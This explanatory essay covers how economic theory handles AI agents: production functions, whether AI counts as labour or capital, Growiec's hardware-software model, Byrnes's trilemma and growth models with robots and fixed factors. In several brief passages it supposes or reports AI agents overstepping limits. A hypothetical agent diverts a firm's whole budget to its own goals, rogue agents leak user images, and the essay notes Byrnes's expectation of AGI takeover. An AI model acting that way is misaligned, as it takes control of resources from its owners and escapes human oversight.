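# Economic theory for AI systems that act as agents

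## Tools, agents and the economic ideas the argument uses

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) mostly model it as equipment that people own, use and collect income from. In a smaller literature, economists and AI safety researchers ask what happens to economic theory when AI systems pursue goals, direct money and machinery, copy themselves, and deal with humans as buyers, employers or rivals. The two groups disagree about what the symbols in their models should represent, but seldom about the algebra. Their disagreement depends on a few ideas from introductory economics.

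### The economic ideas

A *production function* is a formula for the output a producer can get from a set of inputs. Suppose a bakery's daily loaves equal 100 times the square root of (bakers × ovens). Four bakers with four ovens make 400 loaves. With sixteen ovens, the same four bakers make only twice as many, 800, because there are too few of them to fill the ovens. Sixteen bakers with sixteen ovens make 1,600. Models of a country's growth often have the same form, with everyone's work in place of the bakers and all the machines and buildings in place of the ovens.

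The bakers supply *labour* and the ovens are *capital*, the two standard inputs. Labour is work that people do. The bakery can hire bakers but cannot own them, and the number of bakers in town changes slowly. Capital consists of produced things that people own. Somebody built the ovens, and their owner can sell them, order more, and earn a return on them.

Some inputs fit neither description. A *fixed factor* is an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. If the fields around the town yield flour for 1,000 loaves a day, and no flour comes in from elsewhere, then once the bakeries reach that output, more ovens and bakers add nothing, however cheap they become. Bakeries bid against one another for the flour, so the owners of the fields receive much of the gain from better ovens.

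*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource. If a baker can spend the next hour making either $60 worth of bread or $50 worth of cakes, the opportunity cost of choosing bread is $50. This cost arises because one baker cannot do both at once, a limit that may not apply to software that can run in many copies.

A market is in *equilibrium* when supply matches demand at the going price and no one gains by changing their choice. If the townspeople want to buy 600 loaves at $3 and the bakers want to sell 600 at $3, the price stays there. At $2 the buyers might want 800 while the bakers offer 400, and the shortage pushes the price up. The equilibrium price can also depend on how long producers have had to adjust. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in the discussion of *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, gives the example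 of socks: if demand quadruples overnight, they cost more for some weeks or months, until manufacturers have built new factories and the price drops back to roughly where it was. "Equilibrium" can therefore mean the price that clears today's market or the price the market settles at after the factories open, and a market for AI could clear every day without ever settling.

*Property rights* are the rules that determine who may use a thing, sell it, and keep others away from it. The bakery's owner can go home at night because police and courts would act against a neighbour who took the ovens. In most models, economists assume this protection and leave it out of the equations. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right often amounts to a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. Enforcing it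 requires a state that has a monopoly on force, can notice violations, and is willing to act on them.

### From tool to agent

*Tool AI* is AI modelled as equipment that raises its human users' output and makes no economic decisions of its own. Kulveit compares it to a tractor, which makes a farmer more productive but decides very little and cannot learn a new task. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can enter transactions with little human direction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, illustrate the idea with AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's proposed challenge of giving the system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

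Two hypothetical furniture makers have the same staff, workshop and yearly profit of $1 million. The first buys forecasting software. A manager reads the forecasts, orders the timber and decides whom to hire, and the owners pay themselves $400,000 and reinvest the rest. An economist can describe the software with a single number, such as a 10 per cent rise in output per worker. The second firm gives an AI agent access to the company account and an instruction to make the business grow. The agent negotiates with suppliers and chooses among job applicants. It then spends the whole $1 million on new machinery and *compute*, the computing capacity an AI uses when it works.

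One production function could fit both workshops. They differ in the equations for choices, which describe who picks the inputs, for what purpose, and how much of the proceeds reaches a person. To model the second workshop, a modeller needs to specify the agent's goals, which may not be what the owners intended. Researchers call an AI *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The owners still hold legal title to everything in the second workshop, but they have handed over control of it, and that is enough to change where the money goes.

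There is a range between these two firms, which the economist Anton Korinek (2026) divides into four stages in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*. In the first, a spreadsheet computes and a human decides. In the second, a credit-scoring system recommends and a human approves. In the third, a trading algorithm decides within objectives that a human set. In the fourth, an AI interprets its objectives or sets them. Korinek tentatively lists frontier AI systems as examples of this last stage, along with AGI, which is marked with a question mark. Korinek judges that AI is moving rapidly from recommending to deciding, and that economists have thought a lot about the first two stages but have barely begun on the others.

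AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, is AI able to do essentially all the work that capable humans can do. Byrnes describes it as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can found and run companies, do research and pick up new skills on its own. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, says AGI makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with compute. Restrepo's definition leaves open who decides what the compute should do, whereas Byrnes's implies that the AI itself makes decisions, because founding a company requires them. People can therefore use "AGI" to mean either a very large machine or a very large population of entrepreneurs.

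*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This term too leaves the question of agency open, though economists have started to raise it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, name nine "Grand Challenges" for their field, including decision-making power as well as more familiar subjects such as growth and income distribution.

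### What AI agents do in late 2026

AI agents already do a fair amount of ordinary commercial work. They negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, July 2026), and companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Sandle's *The rise of AI agents* (September 2026) reported measurable productivity gains in research, scheduling and document handling, with practical limits on autonomy. By November, people were shopping through AI enough that experts were advising businesses to make their product data machine-readable and set up ways to verify agents, according to International Business Times' *Agentic Commerce Means Companies Have to Relearn Their Audiences* (2026). Agents also step outside their instructions. A September headline among Fortune's *AI agents* stories reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked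 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes close to the second furniture maker. The startup Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the premises and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, according to the company's account in blooloop. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described the agent as in effect the shop's chief executive.

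Humans still control some decisions. The shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). In August Luna sought to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna recommended the dismissal and that humans reviewed it and carried it out. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report that found no customers and a shop losing money fast, so Luna is a long way from Suleyman's $1 million. But Luna still sets the shop's prices and spends its budget, so a model that includes only human decisions will misdescribe the shop whether or not it makes money.

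Researchers have also looked for economic behaviour that arises without explicit economic instructions. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents needed energy to keep operating in environments with limited resources. They produced things of value, exchanged resources, lent one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. The researchers built the scarcity into the environments, which limits what the result implies about agents whose running costs a company pays. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers what would follow if an AI system earned enough to sustain and extend its own operation with no human involved. It treats such systems as a prospect, with technical gaps still to close.

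### The critique of tool models

In their survey for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, the economists Hadfield and Koh observe that their profession has "largely focused on AI as a tool". This work covers how firms adopt AI, how it affects jobs and the wider economy, and the harms that prediction can cause. They criticize the neglect of AI agents but do not argue that the work on tools is wrong.

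Hadfield and Koh caution against keeping existing economic models and simply replacing the people in them with AI agents. The approach has some support, since language models in several experiments have chosen much as textbook agents do, weighing each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the best average. But other tests cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences, and small differences from human behaviour can grow once many agents respond to one another. A developer who trains an AI towards a goal also cannot be sure which goal it has acquired, a difficulty Hadfield and Koh liken to a contract that fails to spell out everything the employer wants. They also cite weak scores on tests of economic reasoning, where the best model of 2024 did only 33 per cent better than guessing. Those scores are now dated, as they warned might happen, but their concern about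 goals does not depend on them, because a more competent agent with the wrong goal is a bigger problem for its owner.

This critique predates current AI agents. At a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, imagined an observer from another galaxy who watches humans and machines interact and wonders which of them is in charge. Korinek thought the observer would see two types of moderately intelligent entity living in symbiosis. Economists instead treat humans as agents and machines as objects, so they count what humans absorb as consumption and what machines absorb as investment. Korinek proposed describing both in the same terms, as entities that use resources, supply services and change in number, and built a formal model that does so.

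Byrnes, writing from outside the economics profession, argued in the January 2025 essay that economists' principles about labour and about manufactured goods contradict each other once a manufactured good can do all the labour. That August, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) extended Byrnes's criticism to the words "labour" and "capital" themselves, the expectation that markets settle, the use of gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of final goods and services) as a gauge of change, and the habit of analysing trade while ignoring theft and killing. Kulveit's February 2026 essay criticised the method of economics, which it described as reducing an enormously complicated world to something like ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but the simplification deserves scrutiny.

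### Four questions for a modeller

Kulveit closes by asking anyone who models the future with economic tools to state their answers to four questions: whether AIs are agents, how the model treats AI consumption, whether AIs own capital, and what system of governance fits the economy they have in mind. A model that leaves these questions out still rests on assumptions about them, usually that AI is a tool, all consumption is human, all owners are people, and the present legal order is permanent.

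Whether AIs are agents determines how many kinds of decision-maker the model contains. If they aren't agents, the modeller can follow the example of the first furniture maker and represent better AI as a larger number in the production function. If they are, the modeller should also state what goals the AIs pursue.

Whether AIs are treated as tools or agents affects what counts as consumption. Standard theory traces all value back to human wants. Firms seek profit, but the profit flows to people, who spend it on things they enjoy. Kulveit argues that if AIs hold capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 60 and 40 go into chips, power and robots. Some years later it produces 500, of which people still consume 60. Output has grown fivefold, but human living standards have not changed.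 If the other 440 units are called "investment", a reader will expect people to benefit eventually, but they may never do so if AIs are directing those units towards their own goals.

Byrnes regards the labelling as mere bookkeeping. In an exchange beneath the August essay, a reader argued that intention separates final consumption from spending meant to bring in more money later. Byrnes replied with the example of slavery, under which food for enslaved farm workers presumably counted as a business cost, like fuel for a tractor. If slavery were replaced by a legally different system that worked the same way, the same food would count as final consumption, and measured GDP would jump although nothing real had changed. On this view, it would be better to ask directly what the AIs are doing and what the humans are getting. This is a sound objection to relying on GDP and a good reason to keep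 the 60 and the 440 in separate columns.

An AI can control a business without owning it. At Andon Market, Luna directs the budget, while Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. A model in which AIs only manage can assign all profit to human shareholders, provided the managers do as the shareholders wish. Once AIs own capital, they receive its returns and can reinvest them, so the modeller has to work out the human share of wealth.

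The question about governance also applies to the bakery's ovens. A forecast in which families live for a century on income from shares assumes that courts and governments will be able and willing to protect shareholders throughout. Kulveit points to colonial and totalitarian regimes as evidence that private property depends on power even when every party is human. An economist may reasonably hold the legal order constant to study something else, as long as they state that assumption and make no claims about worlds in which the order fails.

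The first choice in building or judging an economic model is whether to treat AI as labour, capital or something else in the production function. The formulas for wages and growth depend on this choice.

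## Choosing a category for AI: labour, capital or something else

The bakery's four bakers and four ovens make 400 loaves a day, or 100 × √(4 × 4). Suppose an AI system raises this to 800. An economist could record the AI as twelve extra bakers, as twelve extra ovens, or as a doubling of the multiplier from 100 to 200. All three give 800 loaves, but the choice determines whether the AI halves wages or doubles them. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add, and with this formula half of all output goes to the bakers. If the AI counts as twelve bakers, sixteen bakers split 400 loaves and each human's pay falls from 50 loaves to 25. If it counts as ovens or as a higher multiplier, four bakers split the 400 and each earns 100.

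### What the two words bundle together

"Labour" usually refers to people whom nobody owns, who take about two decades to raise and train, and who can learn, change jobs and start something new. "Capital" usually refers to things that have an owner, are made in factories, do the job they were designed for and stand idle until somebody uses them. Because these properties have mostly gone together, it is easy to forget that each word covers several. The table compares four cases, using Byrnes's definition of AGI, under which an AGI can run companies by itself.

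| | Tractor | Free worker | Enslaved worker | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A person or firm | Nobody | A slaveholder, under the law | A company at first, perhaps later the AI itself |
| Where more come from | Factories | Birth, upbringing and training | Birth, upbringing and training | Copying for the software, factories for the chips and robots |
| Learns new work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
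| Starts projects | No | Yes | Able to, but the slaveholder can forbid it or take the proceeds | Yes, unless its owner prevents it |
| Moves between tasks | Within a narrow range | Yes | Yes, on the slaveholder's orders | Yes |

The tractor fits "capital" on every row and the free worker fits "labour". Kulveit raises slavery as a case where the line between things and people blurs. The law treated enslaved people as property, although they could learn and plan as free workers did, so they fit "capital" on ownership but "labour" on the other rows. AGI would also differ from human workers on reproduction, because a firm that wanted another experienced engineer could copy the one it had. Its ownership is also unsettled, since Kulveit allows that people might own AIs as they own machines, or more as slaveholders owned people, or that AIs might own themselves.

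In an economic model, the ownership row determines who receives the income, and the reproduction row determines how fast the supply can grow. The other three rows determine how much human help the input needs before it produces anything. An economist who writes "AI is capital" makes an assumption about all five, perhaps without meaning to.

### Byrnes's case against both words

Byrnes argues that the terms "labour" and "capital" are separated by a superficial difference, whether something is a flesh-and-blood human, and that they carry unspoken assumptions. AGI is not flesh and blood, so people trained in economics class it as capital, like an injection-moulding machine. Nobody wonders what an injection-moulding machine wants or whether it might take over the world, and Byrnes complains that economists then stop asking those questions about AGI.

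The choice of category affects forecasts of how fast AI will spread. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* suggests that the transition will take decades, because agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. A comment beneath the essay says that decades is a sensible guess if AI is like a new technology, but that the process should take far less time if AI is like an immigrant who arrives educated, acculturated and entrepreneurial. A new machine spreads slowly because people have to decide to buy it and learn how to use it, whereas a skilled immigrant can take an existing job or open a business.

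Economists tend to assume that people will have to do research and development to fit AI to each new use, such as industrial design. Byrnes contrasts this with the human brain: eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and those who want to do industrial design learn how. An ordinary person can also learn to operate a new remotely controlled robot within hours, without any change to that design. An AGI with the same flexibility would need little or no separate development for each industry.

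Calling AGI "labour" also causes problems, because economists are used to workforces that grow slowly and workers who need to eat. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes guesses from how much computation a brain does that even superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. No human workforce has been that cheap or able to grow as fast as factories can make chips.

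The argument is about AGI and applies only partly to the agents of 2026. Luna, for example, runs a shop but forgot its own attendance policy. Byrnes's criticism matters more the more closely a system resembles the last column of the table. "Capital" still fits forecasting software whose forecasts a manager reads and acts on.

### Three replies from economics

A reader of Byrnes's August essay objected that economics already has a suitable concept in *human capital*, the skills and knowledge that people build up through education and experience. People invest in human capital as a firm invests in an oven, and it makes their labour more productive. The concept accounts well for learning, but a surgeon's training can't be copied to another person. A hospital that wants ten more surgeons has to train ten more people, whereas a hospital with a surgical AI could run ten more copies if it had the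 computers and robots. Human capital therefore doesn't account for reproduction, which determines how fast supply can grow.

Another reader quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks AI is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher productivity, but that none of these properly describes its economics. "Productivity" here means *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In the bakery, this is the multiplier. Cowen's answer is reasonable, and it shows that not all economists treat AI as a machine. However, a modeller who accepts it still has to choose the proportions, which affect the wage. Doubling both the bakers and the ovens also gives 800 loaves and leaves the wage at 50, while other mixtures would put the wage anywhere from 25 to 100.

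The most serious reply is that economists who classify AI as capital often reach drastic conclusions anyway. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* observes that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models AGI as compute and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Calling AI capital can even be more revealing than calling it labour. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it is hard to buy talent with money today, but that this changes when AIs can replace workers, because AIs can be cloned.

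These results narrow Byrnes's criticism but do not refute it. The reassuring forecasts come from the further assumption that capital needs people to work it, and economists can drop that assumption while still using the word "capital". Byrnes accepts something close to this, and told a critic that the criticism was aimed at mental habits and snap reactions that go beyond any formal model.

### Hardware and software

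A different solution is to divide inputs by whether they supply physical action or information, regardless of whether they are human. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec (2019) proposed this in *The Hardware-Software Model*, and Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) developed it into a theory of long-run growth in *Hardware and software*.

They start from the premise that all output comes from physical action that somebody or something initiates on purpose. Sawing a plank takes an arm or a power saw, and it takes a person or a program to choose where to cut. The saw can replace the arm and the program can replace the person. But more sawing is no use to someone who does not know where to cut. In symbols:

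Output = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

L is human physical labour and K is physical capital, and their sum is *hardware*. H is human thinking and Ψ is digital software, including AI, and their sum is *software*. Adding the terms makes people and machines substitutes within each pair. The function F makes hardware and software complements, so each is more useful when there is more of the other, and output is zero if either is missing.

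The expanded version shows where each quantity comes from:

Output = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

N is the number of workers, each of whom supplies ζ units of physical work and has skill h. A fraction χ of physical capital, K, is compute, and ψ is the capability of its software. A is technological knowledge, which multiplies both human and digital thinking because both can follow the same instructions. Skill has an upper limit because people cannot rewire their brains and do not live for ever. The stock of compute, χK, can keep growing relative to the population, and the software can run on all of it because copying software costs almost nothing.

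Familiar models are special cases of this equation. If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are both zero and the equation becomes F(K, AhN), the textbook function of capital and labour. The categories "capital" and "labour" therefore suited an industrial economy well, because engines moved things and people directed the engines.

Growiec and colleagues use the division to separate *mechanization*, in which machines replace human muscle, from *automation*, in which software replaces human thought. They argue that machines replaced human physical labour long ago, as they replaced horses. Workers who lost manual jobs moved into jobs that required thinking, so we can't use that history to predict what happens when software takes over the thinking.

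A made-up economy illustrates the equation. Output equals the smaller of hardware and software, the strictest form of complementarity the framework allows. People supply 10 units of physical action and 80 of thinking. Machines supply 90 units of action, and digital software supplies 20 of thinking. Hardware (total action) and software (total thinking) are therefore both 100, and so is output. The table shows what happens as machines and compute multiply while the population and its knowledge stay the same. In the last column, some of the thinking requires people, who can do enough of it to support at most 150 units of output.

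| Machines and compute | Hardware | Software | Output if AI can do all the thinking | Output if some thinking requires people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10× | 910 | 280 | 280 | 150 |
| 100× | 9,010 | 2,080 | 2,080 | 150 |
| 1,000× | 90,010 | 20,080 | 20,080 | 150 |

In the last column, human thinking is a bottleneck, and output can grow only as new knowledge makes each thinker more effective. With full automation of thinking, the first tenfold increase in machines and compute raises output less than threefold, but the last raises it almost tenfold because people by then supply only 0.4 per cent of the thinking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts the historical growth of compute at 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the growth rate of world output. *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's summary for general readers, adds that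 under full automation people would find work only while they were price-competitive with AI, and that labour's share of income would drop toward zero.

The example assumes that machines can already replace human hands. If AI could do all the thinking but some physical tasks still required people, physical work would become the bottleneck. Because hardware and software are complements, cheap thinking would make physical work more valuable, and manual workers could do well for a while, perhaps taking instructions from software. This would end once robots could do those tasks too, since an employer would pay a person no more than the cost of having a machine do the same work. Growiec and Prettner leave human physical labour out of their forecasts. With full automation, their equation reduces in the long run to output = a constant × K, which no longer includes the size of the human population.

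Some historical evidence supports the framework. Growiec and colleagues applied it to the United States from 1968 to 2019 and found that machines' share of hardware and digital software's share of software both rose. Human capital contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. But they fitted the data with the version of the framework in which human thinking and digital software are complements, because the scope for automation was limited in those years. Their results therefore cannot test the prediction that the two will become substitutes.

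The equation also treats energy, raw materials and data as free and unlimited. It uses the same symbol, Ψ, for a spreadsheet and an AGI, although only the AGI can start a company, and it has no term for whose purpose production serves. Growiec and Prettner approach this last issue by counting management and political decisions among the tasks that production requires. They argue that if people keep making those decisions, human thinking remains a bottleneck, so explosive growth requires AI to take over decision-making. This holds for decisions that multiply as output grows, but it is less convincing for a board that approves one budget a year, which might not slow production much.

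### Modelling an AI as a firm

A commenter on Kulveit's essay suggested modelling an AI as a firm. If an AI makes a company's management decisions, customers and competitors have to respond to those decisions, and it makes no difference to them that the decisions come from a machine the company owns or rents.

In the commenter's version, AI firms know more than the people they deal with and have lower *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. High-frequency traders already profit from speed in this way. When an algorithm detects a new order to buy, it buys the best offers on the market first and resells to the original buyer. The commenter would also treat an AI developer's own models as subcontractors whose contracts strongly favour the developer. Economists could then use *principal-agent theory*, which studies how to get someone else to act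 in your interest when you cannot observe everything they do.

Treating the AI as a firm suits Andon Market better than treating it as labour or capital. Someone selling candles to Luna is dealing with a shopkeeper, and it would help them to consider what the shopkeeper is trying to achieve. Legally, though, Luna is not a firm, and a supplier with an unpaid bill would presumably have to pursue Andon Labs. Economists also usually assume that firms seek profit for their owners, which a misaligned AI might not do. And a firm still produces things from inputs, so anyone modelling its production has to decide whether the AI inside it is more like labour or capital. It is also unclear how large such firms would become, since AI could lower the cost of both buying through markets and managing work within a firm.

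In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) keep labour, capital and the firm but consider them insufficient. They add *action capacity*, the ability of a system of people and machines to act reliably, efficiently, verifiably and legitimately. It depends on human judgement, software agents, robots, compute, energy and audit trails, among other things. This list is useful for checking what a model might have omitted, but nobody can yet measure much of it. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that global data on delegated tasks, audit logs and human overrides do not exist. Korinek avoids having to choose a category by describing humans and machines with the same equations.

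### A rule for choosing

The best category depends on the question the model has to answer, and on which of the AI's properties affect the answer.

| Question | Category to start with | Sign that it is the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the income while people own the AI? | Capital | The AI decides how to spend the income, or the model leaves machines idle for lack of operators they do not need |
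| How quickly can AI move into existing jobs? | Labour | The AI workforce grows only as fast as a human population, or the model treats its earnings as household income |
| What limits growth in the long run? | Hardware and software | The answer changes once the modeller includes electricity or land, or asks who makes the decisions |
| On what terms does the AI deal with others? | A firm | Nobody can tell where one AI ends and the next begins, or people make all the important decisions |

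It is worth rerunning any model with the AI in a different category to check whether the conclusion depends on the label. If the conclusion reverses, as it did for the bakers' wages, the modeller should justify each assumption separately instead of relying on the label: who owns the AI, how quickly its supply can grow, and what it can do without people.

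## Checking whether supply, demand and growth models still apply

Economists have one well-supported rule about the price of work and another about the price of manufactured goods. An AGI would both do work and be manufactured, so both rules apply to it, but they lead to opposite conclusions about its price.

### Byrnes's trilemma

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes lists three principles, each of which has a good historical record.

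Principle A concerns workers. When a city's population grows, wages may dip for a while because employers have more people to choose from. But the newcomers also start businesses, buy things and find new work, so demand for labour catches up with supply. Wages may even end up higher, as they often do in dense cities. Economists call the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work to share out the *lump of labour* fallacy.

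Principle B is that when demand for a product rises, its price may jump until manufacturers build new factories, but then it usually falls below the original price, because producing more brings economies of scale and pays for research. An *experience curve* describes this decline as the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles.

Principle C is that whole economies never keep growing at rates near 100 per cent a year. In a May 2026 talk, the growth economist Charles Jones shows that average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century (Jones 2026, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not change that trend much.

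The price of an hour of AGI work includes the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots it uses. Under Principle A, this price stays high because AGIs keep finding valuable things to do, however many there are. Under Principle B, it ends up low because factories keep making more AGIs at a falling cost. The price would also limit what people could earn in the same jobs.

Both principles can operate together only if the quantity of AGI never stops growing. High earnings attract investment, investment lowers the cost, and the cheaper AGIs are used for still more work. But Principle C rules out such explosive growth, so anyone forecasting the effects of AGI has to give up at least one of the three principles.

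| Principle given up | What has to happen | Price of AGI work | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AGIs run short of valuable things to do | Low | Moderate |
| B | Something stops factories from making more AGI cheaply | High | Moderate |
| C | Supply and demand both keep expanding | Depends on which expands faster | Explosive |

Byrnes would give up principle C if markets and the rule of law survive, but mainly expects AGI to take over and make the question moot. Principle C seems the weakest of the three. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Clancy and the research scientist Besiroglu discussed whether its record is as good as it looks. Besiroglu pointed out that growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that several East Asian economies grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted both points but replied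 that nobody attributes those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that economic models become less reliable the further one takes them from the conditions they were built to explain.

### What investors do when costs keep falling

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of AGI work costs $10 to provide and earns $20, and that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original level. The table shows what happens if the value of the work stays at $20, as Principle A implies.

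| Doublings | Cumulative output | Cost per hour | Profit per hour | Profit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $8.00 | $12.00 | $1.50 |
| 5 | 32 | $3.28 | $16.72 | $5.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $1.07 | $18.93 | $17.63 |

In Byrnes's sock market, new factories soon bring profits back down. Here, profits grow with every round of building, so investors have more reason to expand after ten doublings than they had at the start. They would stop only when they could not get more chips, power or factory sites.

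The result changes if the value of the work also falls. Suppose each doubling lowers it by 30 per cent, because the best opportunities are used up first. Value then drops faster than cost, and the two meet after about five doublings, at a little over $3 an hour. Investors stop expanding at that point, and the market settles much as the sock market does. If value falls by less than 20 per cent per doubling, it stays above cost and expansion continues. So a forecaster needs to estimate both rates. Byrnes complains that people on each side of the debate usually assume one and ignore the other.

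Two comments beneath Byrnes's essay complicate this picture. One is that AGI has many markets, which may behave differently. Programming could have plenty of cheap AI while nursing still had too little, and the average price would depend on the mix. A similar shift in the mix raised average hourly earnings in the United States during the pandemic, when the work that continued was disproportionately well paid.

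The other way out of the trilemma depends on what "high" and "low" are relative to. A chip could earn a lot compared with its cost of production while costing very little compared with the whole economy. In that sense A and B can both be true. But the chip's price becomes tiny relative to the economy because the economy has grown enormous, so this way out also gives up Principle C.

### Whether the market for AGI has an equilibrium

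Byrnes goes further and argues that a market for AGI has no equilibrium. If either the supply curve or the demand curve stayed still, the other would eventually settle. Since both keep moving, they "race each other outwards" until solar cells and factories cover the Earth.

An economist can accept all of this and still say that the market is in equilibrium every day. Suppose firms want to rent 1,000 AGIs today at $20 an hour, and 1,000 are available. A year later they want a million at $20, and a million are available. The quantity has grown a thousandfold, and the market has cleared the whole time. Economists call this a *dynamic equilibrium* and routinely use the idea to study growing economies.

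Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which competitive markets allocate workers and machines to tasks at every moment. In one version, income still becomes infinite within a few decades. This is not a literal forecast, but it shows that assuming equilibrium does not by itself imply slow growth.

Byrnes is therefore right that the market might never settle, but supply and demand can still determine the price of renting an AGI next month. The standard classroom exercise, which compares prices before and after a single shift in one curve while the other stays fixed, fails for AGI because both curves keep moving. The modeller has to specify how fast each one is moving, which requires a model of growth.

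### Growth when every input can be produced

The simplest such model has only robots, which can produce everything, including more robots. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, sets it out in an August 2026 essay (Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). There are K robots, and each produces A units of output a year. One unit is enough to make one new robot.

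1. Total output is A × K.
2. A fraction s of output goes into new robots, which adds sAK robots a year.
3. A fraction d of the existing robots wears out, which removes dK.
4. The number of robots therefore changes by sAK − dK.
5. Dividing by K gives the growth rate: g = sA − d.

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, an A of 1/3 gives growth of 0.1 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. A robot takes three years to produce enough to make another robot, and the economy doubles in about 14 years. If A is 2, a robot takes six months, growth is 0.6 − 0.05, or 55 per cent a year, and the economy doubles in about 19 months. Growth reaches 100 per cent a year when A is 3.5. Byrnes expects growth far above that, so at this saving rate each robot would have to produce enough to make another in well under four months.

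The human population does not appear in the formula. In the bakery, each extra oven added less output than the one before because there were only four bakers to use the ovens. A robot that can do every job supplies its own labour, so the thousandth robot adds as much output as the first.

The choice between tools and agents enters the model through the saving rate s. If a whole economy reinvested everything, as the furniture workshop's AI agent did, s would be 1. Even with an A of 1/3, the economy would then grow by 28 per cent a year instead of 5, but people would have nothing left to consume.

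If robots improve, A rises and growth accelerates. To illustrate how far this might go, Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. This shows that no law of nature limits self-copying to the speed at which humans reproduce or today's factories produce. But it gives little idea of what engineers could achieve, and as Trammell acknowledges, octopuses reproduce that fast only with enough natural resources.

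### Adding a fixed factor

The formula assumes that the economy can make more of everything it uses. Suppose production also needs land, and output follows the same square-root rule as the bakery:

Output = 2 × √(robots × land)

Robots and land both start at 1, so A, the output per robot, is 2 and growth is 55 per cent, as before. Land stays at 1 while the robots multiply, so each robot has less land to work with and A falls.

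| Robots | Output | Output per robot (A) | Growth in robots (0.3A − 0.05) | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 55% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 10% | 13 |
| 36 | 12 | 0.33 | 5% | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 1% | About 70 |
| 144 | 24 | 0.17 | 0% | Never quite reached |

Growth in the number of robots falls from 55 per cent to 5 per cent after 25 years, and output grows only about half as fast. By the end, new robots only replace those that wear out. Output has risen twelvefold by then, so the fixed factor stops growth without preventing a transformation.

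Better technology can offset the shortage of land. To keep growth at 55 per cent, the technology multiplier in front of the square root would have to rise by about 24 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a human economy, though perhaps not for one in which AIs do the research.

The distance to the limit also matters. Land is fixed, but most of it has no factories or solar panels on it, and an economy using a tiny part of a resource can double many times before running short. The race between Byrnes's two curves stops only once the Earth's surface is full, so the trilemma essay also has a fixed factor, but one that limits growth at a much higher level of output. Trammell's list of possible limits includes natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested transport routes, parts of governance and "the human touch". Trammell estimates a chance of about one in three that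 something in fixed supply permanently caps GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

### Tasks that hold everything else back

Human work can also be a fixed factor, if production needs a task that machines cannot do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates Restrepo's formal definition, under which a task is a *bottleneck* if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of the task done or the value of doing slightly more of it also grows without limit. If every house needs a human inspector, a builder with a million robots still has to wait for the inspector, whose time becomes extremely valuable.

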